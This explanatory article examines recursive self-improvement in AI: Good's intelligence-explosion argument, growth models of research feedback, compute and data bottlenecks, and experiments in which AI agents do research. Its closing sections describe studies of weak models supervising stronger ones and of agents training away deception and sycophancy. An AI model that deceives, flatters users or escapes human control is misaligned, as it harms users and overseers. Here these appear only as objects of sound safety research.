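# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the intelligence explosion argument and the evidence from inside AI companies

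## Good's argument and what it means for an AI company

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. If the loop is strong enough, AI capability could keep accelerating without extra people or computers. Researchers call that outcome an intelligence explosion. The idea dates from the late 1950s, and for half a century mainly philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers discussed it. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now use their models to write code and run experiments for later models, so researchers can test parts of the argument with measurements.

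### The argument, step by step

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. As a list of premises and conclusions, it runs roughly like this:

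1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
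5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

As Gizmodo points out, people who quote Good often leave out the proviso about docility and the paper's opening sentence, in which he said that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought that people needed the machine but might fail to control it. The 1959 report had already named Utopia and extermination as possible outcomes.

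The definition and the claim about design are hard to dispute, and together they imply one round of improvement. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than people are, then it can design something better than itself. An explosion requires many more rounds, and the improvements must not shrink so fast that progress levels off. Good did not argue that these conditions would hold. His argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that better designers produce proportionally better designs.

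The philosopher David Chalmers made that premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between AI₁ and its creator. Suppose that each system in the series creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention intervenes. By mathematical induction the series continues, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as perhaps the most promising place to challenge the argument. Intelligence may have a ceiling,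 more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

When machines design better machines, the total improvement depends on how large each generation's gain is. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. If every generation instead improves on the last by 10%, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

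Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Chalmers lists this forecast alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which was also wrong. The missed dates are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not refute Good's argument, which is about what happens once a capable enough machine exists.

Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a general quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming (better programmers can write programs that program better still), and a link between that ability and others that people care about. This is the version that matters for an AI company, because a model that is useful at AI research can contribute to its successor without surpassing people at everything.

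### From one machine to a whole company

For a long time, people usually pictured recursive self-improvement as a single program that inspects and rewrites its own code. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces this narrow meaning to Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Today's models are poorly suited to this because training produces a vast set of numbers that nobody fully understands, and a model has no special insight into its own. An AI system working on its successor does much what a human researcher does: it curates data, tunes settings, adjusts training environments and checks whether the scores go up. Lermen expects this to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback than a program that understood its own workings would have.

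Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, makes a related point in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Drexler describes a distributed process in which many tools each make research somewhat easier, and some of those tools are products of that research. In one example that predates chatbots, researchers once had to work out by hand the calculus needed to train each new family of neural networks. Software such as Theano automated this, which let many more people build and try out networks.

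In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks the AI industry what the "self" in self-improvement is. For a company today, the best answer is probably the whole organisation, including its people, models, code, data and computers. Good (1962) had already allowed for a similar idea when he wrote that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many.

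### How a company makes a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has broken down the work behind them into tasks, as labour economists do with jobs. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

In an invented example, a team suspects that a model would reason better if its training data included more worked mathematics. Someone has to *decide* whether to assign people and computers to the idea. The team then *designs* an experiment, choosing which data mixtures to compare and how large the test models should be, and *builds* it by writing the code and assembling the dataset. To *run* it, they launch the training jobs, watch for failures and keep a large cluster of chips working. They *analyze* the results,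 asking among other things whether a gain in a small model would also appear in a large one. Finally, they *communicate* what they found, which informs the next decision. Developing one model takes many such cycles, and the ideas that succeed go into the main training run.

The phases take unequal amounts of time. AI researchers told Epoch AI in interviews that hypotheses are quick to produce and implementation is slow, although both are crucial. Coding is therefore an obvious place for AI to help, but the benefit is limited. Suppose that building and running take 60% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only a little more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the part that has not sped up is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as the company's models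 produced more code, human review of it became a bottleneck.

AI companies need computing power, or compute, for more than one part of the cycle. Training compute is what a company uses to train a model, and research compute is what it uses for experiments other than the final training run. AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how far AI companies can substitute thinking for research compute. The worry is that if a thousand automated researchers are all waiting for the same chips, another thousand will add little.

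Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computing power. One simple measure, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text. By 2026 that had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. A company that uses ten times as much training compute, with methods 2.5 times as efficient, has raised its effective compute 25-fold.

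The two factors are less independent than multiplying them suggests. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, observes in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. These terms still let us state precisely what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. More capable models do more of the research, which yields algorithmic progress. That progress raises effective compute even when the company buys no new chips, and higher effective compute gives more capable models.

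### Stages of automation and a disputed name

AI can take part in this work to different degrees. At first it assists researchers, who ask it for a piece of code, check it and carry on. Later, AI does most of the work, while people set the goals, judge the results and choose what to scale up. In the last stage, full recursive self-improvement, AI designs and trains its successor without people.

Both of OpenAI's milestones seem to belong to the middle stage. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) explains that such a system could set its own research questions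 and would need less supervision, but OpenAI still describes it as working under people.

A company can reach a stage in some of its work before the rest. Epoch AI rates each task separately on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 2 it assists, at 4 it leads while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Writing code may rate near the top while choosing what to work on stays near the bottom. In *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Béchard quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who described the position as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

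OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies it wherever "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", which covers the whole range, and adds the word "full" for the end point. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI can therefore report early signs of recursive self-improvement in its current systems without contradicting Anthropic, which writes "We are not there yet". Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found so many definitions that they stopped using the term in a technical sense. METR (2026) notes that some people apply it to any feedback, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

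### A faster pace and a rising pace

Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's inference because the share of the work that AI does not by itself determine the pace of progress. Even if AI research is fully automated, an explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short. Progress can also speed up while people are still doing much of the work.

When AI tools raise the pace of progress, the effect can take several forms. The table gives invented figures for a company whose methods used to double in efficiency every year. In the first row AI has no effect, and in the other three it doubles the pace in the first year.

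| What AI does to the pace | Doublings in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Efficiency after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 times the start |
| One-off speed-up | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 32 times |
| Lasting faster rate | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 256 times |
| Rate that keeps rising | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | about 3,000 times |

A tool could cause a one-off speed-up by clearing a backlog of delayed experiments, or by making researchers more productive once and then not improving further while the remaining ideas get harder. The rate stays higher only if something keeps offsetting that growing difficulty, such as tools that keep improving or a budget that grows faster than before. The rate keeps rising only if growth in research capacity more than offsets the difficulty. These three cases look the same after one year. A steep curve alone is not evidence of acceleration, because steady doubling always curves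 upward on an ordinary graph, as it does for the company with no help from AI.

A company that buys many more chips every year may progress ever faster with only modest help from its models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only when AI systems are sufficient to keep progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time, though most writers use the phrase more loosely. Self-sustaining acceleration can still fade after a while as a bottleneck tightens.

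An intelligence explosion also need not be visible when it starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to model whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. In this model, progress can be rapid while each improvement's effects are dying away, and it can look ordinary after the effects have begun to compound.

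## When the feedback loop sustains itself and when it dies out

The loop speeds up when AI adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find. Most formal models of recursive self-improvement adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of a stock of ideas.

### The simplest model

Let A be the level of a company's software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let E be research effort, which for now just means the number of equally skilled researchers. Then

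dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the software improves, and c is a constant that sets the units. λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · E^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1 and the team's size is fixed, the percentage growth rate halves every time the software doubles.

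If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, but each doubling takes longer than the one before if λ is smaller. The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β, so the tipping point is r = 1.

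The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ (here equal to r) | Months for doublings 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | Every later doubling falls within about 75 months of the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the last, so the software would double infinitely many times within a finite period of 12/(1 − 0.841), or about 75 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and nothing real can sustain it for long. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that friction in finite systems usually brings the growth rate down well before that point, so the curve ends up S-shaped. The meaningful prediction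 is that doublings get shorter until something outside the equation slows them down.

A λ of 1.25 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed. The more realistic pair λ = 1 and β = 0.8 has the same r. With these values, the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the whole series takes about 93 months. So r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the separate values of λ and β determine how fast.

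Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a version of this argument without calculus in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. If the next two take 6 and 18 papers, progress slows, and the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down when it needs more. In this example, r is the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.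 It is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

A loop that is dying out can still be fast for a while. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five together give a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

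### An older version of the question, and an objection from logic

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI spends thinking on improving itself, and the question is how much extra thinking ability it gets back. Yudkowsky compared this with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile gives rise to, and described three cases:

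- **k below 1.** Many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests an amount of work w might get back only about log(w), and reinvesting that would add very little.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **k far above 1.** An AI improves its own algorithms and hardware much faster than people ever could. The argument for this case is that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*, so returns on better brains were not shrinking steeply.

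Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary argument is heavily simplified, and it concerns natural selection rather than research. He doesn't estimate k in the paper, but proposes that each side of the debate write down its return curve so that historical evidence can count against that curve. The equation above is one such curve.

Some objections are logical rather than quantitative. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so such a machine could miss helpful changes. This limit applies to self-improvement by proof. An AI company trains a model, tests it and keeps what works, which doesn't require a proof but also doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement.

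### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If research effort grows at a steady rate g_E and software efficiency at a steady rate g_A, then software's growth rate, c · E^λ · A^(−β), stays constant only when λ · g_E equals β · g_A. So r = g_A/g_E, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, mostly from Epoch AI. For computer vision, the median is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made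 after the main training run might double r and that entirely new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess is about 1 to 4.

They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power kept growing while they made this progress. According to Genewein and colleagues, better chips and rising investment have together multiplied the hardware available for AI almost fourfold a year. If some of the progress came from this extra hardware, the same researchers would have found less with fixed hardware.

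The final range is centred near 1 on a logarithmic scale, and much of its width comes from judgement. More data on computer vision would narrow the 0.8 to 2.4 range, but wouldn't determine how far to adjust it for new capabilities or for fixed hardware.

For language models, even the numerator of r, the rate of algorithmic progress, is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for frontier companies ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the main training phase to 10-fold a year for the whole process. They assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of three gives an r of about 0.8 for the low estimate, at which the loop would die out, and 2.1 for the high one, at which it would accelerate.

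### The work that AI has not sped up

So far AI has done all the research. If it makes only a fraction p of the work s times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Making 90% of the work 100 times faster gives 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times overall. If the automated part became a million times faster, the total would still be just under 10. Better software would then add almost nothing to research effort, and the feedback would stop.

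The usual reply is that both the 90% and the organisation of the work will change. People whose tasks AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. A team can also make more use of the steps that have become easy, for instance by running many rough analyses instead of relying on one expert's judgement. Later models also take over more of the remaining work.

Tadepalli (2026) models these replies in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI labour is unlimited on 90% of tasks and people can move to the rest, research can reach at most 10 times the human-only level when every task must be done in fixed proportion, as in Amdahl's law. The ceiling is higher if abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others, reaching about 370 times the human-only level at the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling further.

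Tadepalli finds that the loop sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains let the same chips supply more AI labour, while capability gains keep shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Neither can replace the other. A million copies of a weak model can't do a task that is beyond it, just as no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a model can do every task but stays expensive to run, the same chips are only divided among more tasks.

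Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the loop sustains itself only if both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustains itself in 49% of simulations that draw each input at random from its range of uncertainty.

That 49% largely reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but it does so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. The capability figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on METR's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli has to assume that progress on METR's software and research tasks carries over to the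 rest of AI research, including choosing what to work on. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Research compute as a second input

Research effort E also depends on research compute K, which stays fixed in a software-only loop while labour L grows. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends crucially on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

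At σ = 1, economists use the Cobb-Douglas formula, E = K^γ · L^(1−γ), where γ is compute's share. If labour doubles and compute doesn't, effort rises only by a factor of 2^(1−γ). Only labour's share feeds back, so the condition for acceleration becomes (1 − γ) · r > 1. A loop with r = 1.25 would accelerate if labour were the only input, but if compute's share is 40%, the product is 0.75 and the loop dies out. With equal shares, r would have to be above 2. If a company spends its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending is a guide to its share in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Taken at face value, that estimate means r would have to be above about 3 for the loop to accelerate.

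When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research. Davidson works out how high it is in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the standard formula

E = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here α is the weight on compute. When ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero. With K set to 1, effort can never exceed α^(1/ρ). Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight, which leads to these limits:

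| ρ | σ | Fastest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | No limit |

The limits also depend on α. If compute's weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the limit in the second row would fall from 6 to about 2.4.

Once research nears its maximum pace, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, growth can become explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. With σ above 1, compute doesn't limit growth in the long run, and the condition for explosive growth is again that r exceeds 1.

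Epoch AI has used this argument against an explosion driven by software alone. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is close to the second row of the table.

#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought a lot more of it per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

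They then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which get more expensive as models grow. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions. This specification all but rules out an explosion, while the earlier one allows it.

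The data can't show which estimate is right. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed over the decade, both could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also doubtful because accounting for the size of training runs changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

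#### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson argues that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

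A second reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed, because more efficient algorithms let each experiment use less compute. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that these don't need less compute as the frontier moves. But over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

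The record of the past decade is the best evidence here because it comes from AI rather than from factories. But research staff and total computing power both grew quickly over that period, and the growth of either could have hidden a bottleneck. Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is a judgement, based partly on conversations with researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early.

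Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute holds the loop back only in its later stages. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a software-only explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. In one experiment suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, and a much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

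### Training time

A better model can't help with research until it has been trained, which can take months for a frontier model. If every generation needs a long training run, the loop can repeat only a few times a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies choose how long to train. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could train for a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Each run could be a bit shorter than the last, so training time has no fixed minimum. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by adding shorter rounds of training or building better software around it. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

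*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates these two effects mathematically. Its reproduction number is

closure × gain / hardening

*Gain* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. *Closure* is the fraction of that potential that reaches the successor model after testing, review and training. *Hardening* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If closure is complete and research follows the simple equation above, gain is λ, hardening is β, and the reproduction number is r.

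The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast the loop can grow, but it is not part of this ratio. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many chips and researchers the company adds. Delay also limited the speed in Yudkowsky's nuclear example. The first pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

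The paper also simulates the time from AGI (here, broad human-level competence) to superintelligence. It takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with weak feedback that never pushes the reproduction number above 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. In all these runs, progress eventually becomes hard enough to end any self-amplifying phase, unless a new research approach makes further gains possible. These durations are not forecasts, because the strength of the feedback and how quickly progress gets harder are illustrative choices, and the six-month delay is only a plausible guess. The delay should be the easiest of the three to measure, since companies know how long their own development cycles last.

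The loop may also extend beyond any one company. If improvements spread through papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs, the industry can be self-amplifying even when no single company is. An accurate estimate of r from inside one company could then leave out the industry-wide acceleration.

### Data, scale and gains that do not carry over

The core loop assumes that better algorithms make models better at research. That link can weaken in several ways.

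Data may run short. Some researchers argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that a company can benefit only once from removing poor text from a training set. The reply is that AI can help produce new data, including the automatically scored practice tasks that companies use in reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. The dispute is over how much capability improves per unit of algorithmic progress when the data stays the same. This is poorly measured, and there are hardly any public estimates of what companies spend on data.

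Some methods help only in large models. By one estimate, algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 in frontier ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, and after that the company has to buy more chips. This is a serious problem for any estimate of r that treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable. But researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. With compute fixed, they might look for and find other methods. Historical data can't show whether they would, because compute has kept growing.

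AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress will probably come in growth spurts, which stall when the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

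A related worry is that models get better at research tasks with a quick, clear score but stay weak at choosing directions or judging ambiguous results. Progress could then accelerate on the measured tasks without leading to major new ideas or much improvement in the rest of the economy. The counterargument is that an AI system optimising only benchmark scores might still discover something useful more widely, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Records of which kinds of algorithm AI improves most would help settle this, but little of that information is public.

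### The link between capability and research

Cunningham and colleagues reduce most of these disputes to one product. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The calculation uses a value of about 1 for the return to research, which corresponds to r. It measures the effect of algorithms on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Historically, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one extra point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

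They had almost no direct evidence on the remaining term, so they made a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If that was true and AI gave no help at the start of the period, productivity rose about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

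This suggests that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but the evidence is weak. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the latest points may have had a larger effect. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that return were 2, as the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress imply, about 8% per point would be enough.

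Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, discussed it in a short 2026 note for METR. They call the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop, and describe their calibration as a very loose first draft. They consider reasons an acceleration might die out, including shortages of data and of each kind of compute, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". To measure the uncertain relationship, Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become when the model they work with gets more capable.

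## Experiments that give AI systems research work to do

The least certain part of the self-improvement loop is how much more research a company gets from a more capable model. A direct way to study this is to give models a research task, score the result and compare it with people's results. Models have improved quickly on such tests since 2025, and on some they now do far better than people. It is much harder to tell from the scores how fast a company's research is progressing.

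### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and it has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

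The 52-fold speed-up applies to one piece of code, and its size depends on how much waste that code contained at the start. If a program leaves a chip idle 98% of the time, a clever rewrite could make it 50 times as fast. The same skill would gain much less on the code that trains frontier models, which engineers have spent years tuning. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real training speed-up, and puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with a person.

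The comparison with a person is also limited because it covers only a few hours of human work. METR (2026) observes that agents have tended to beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, and compares this to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly and then stops making progress, however long it runs. A person starts more slowly but can keep finding other kinds of improvements, so an agent's lead after eight hours may disappear after eight weeks.

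### Safety research with a score

Anthropic published a more open-ended experiment in April 2026. The research question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

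Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, shared findings and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

The effort was unequal, since two people working a 40-hour week put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. More seriously, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% shows that they could solve the problem as posed, but not that they found a method Anthropic could use.

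Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, checked more carefully whether such gains carry over. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and post the score where the other agents could see it.

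Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

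For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But only the agents could see a score and revise their methods. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match, not as a direct comparison.

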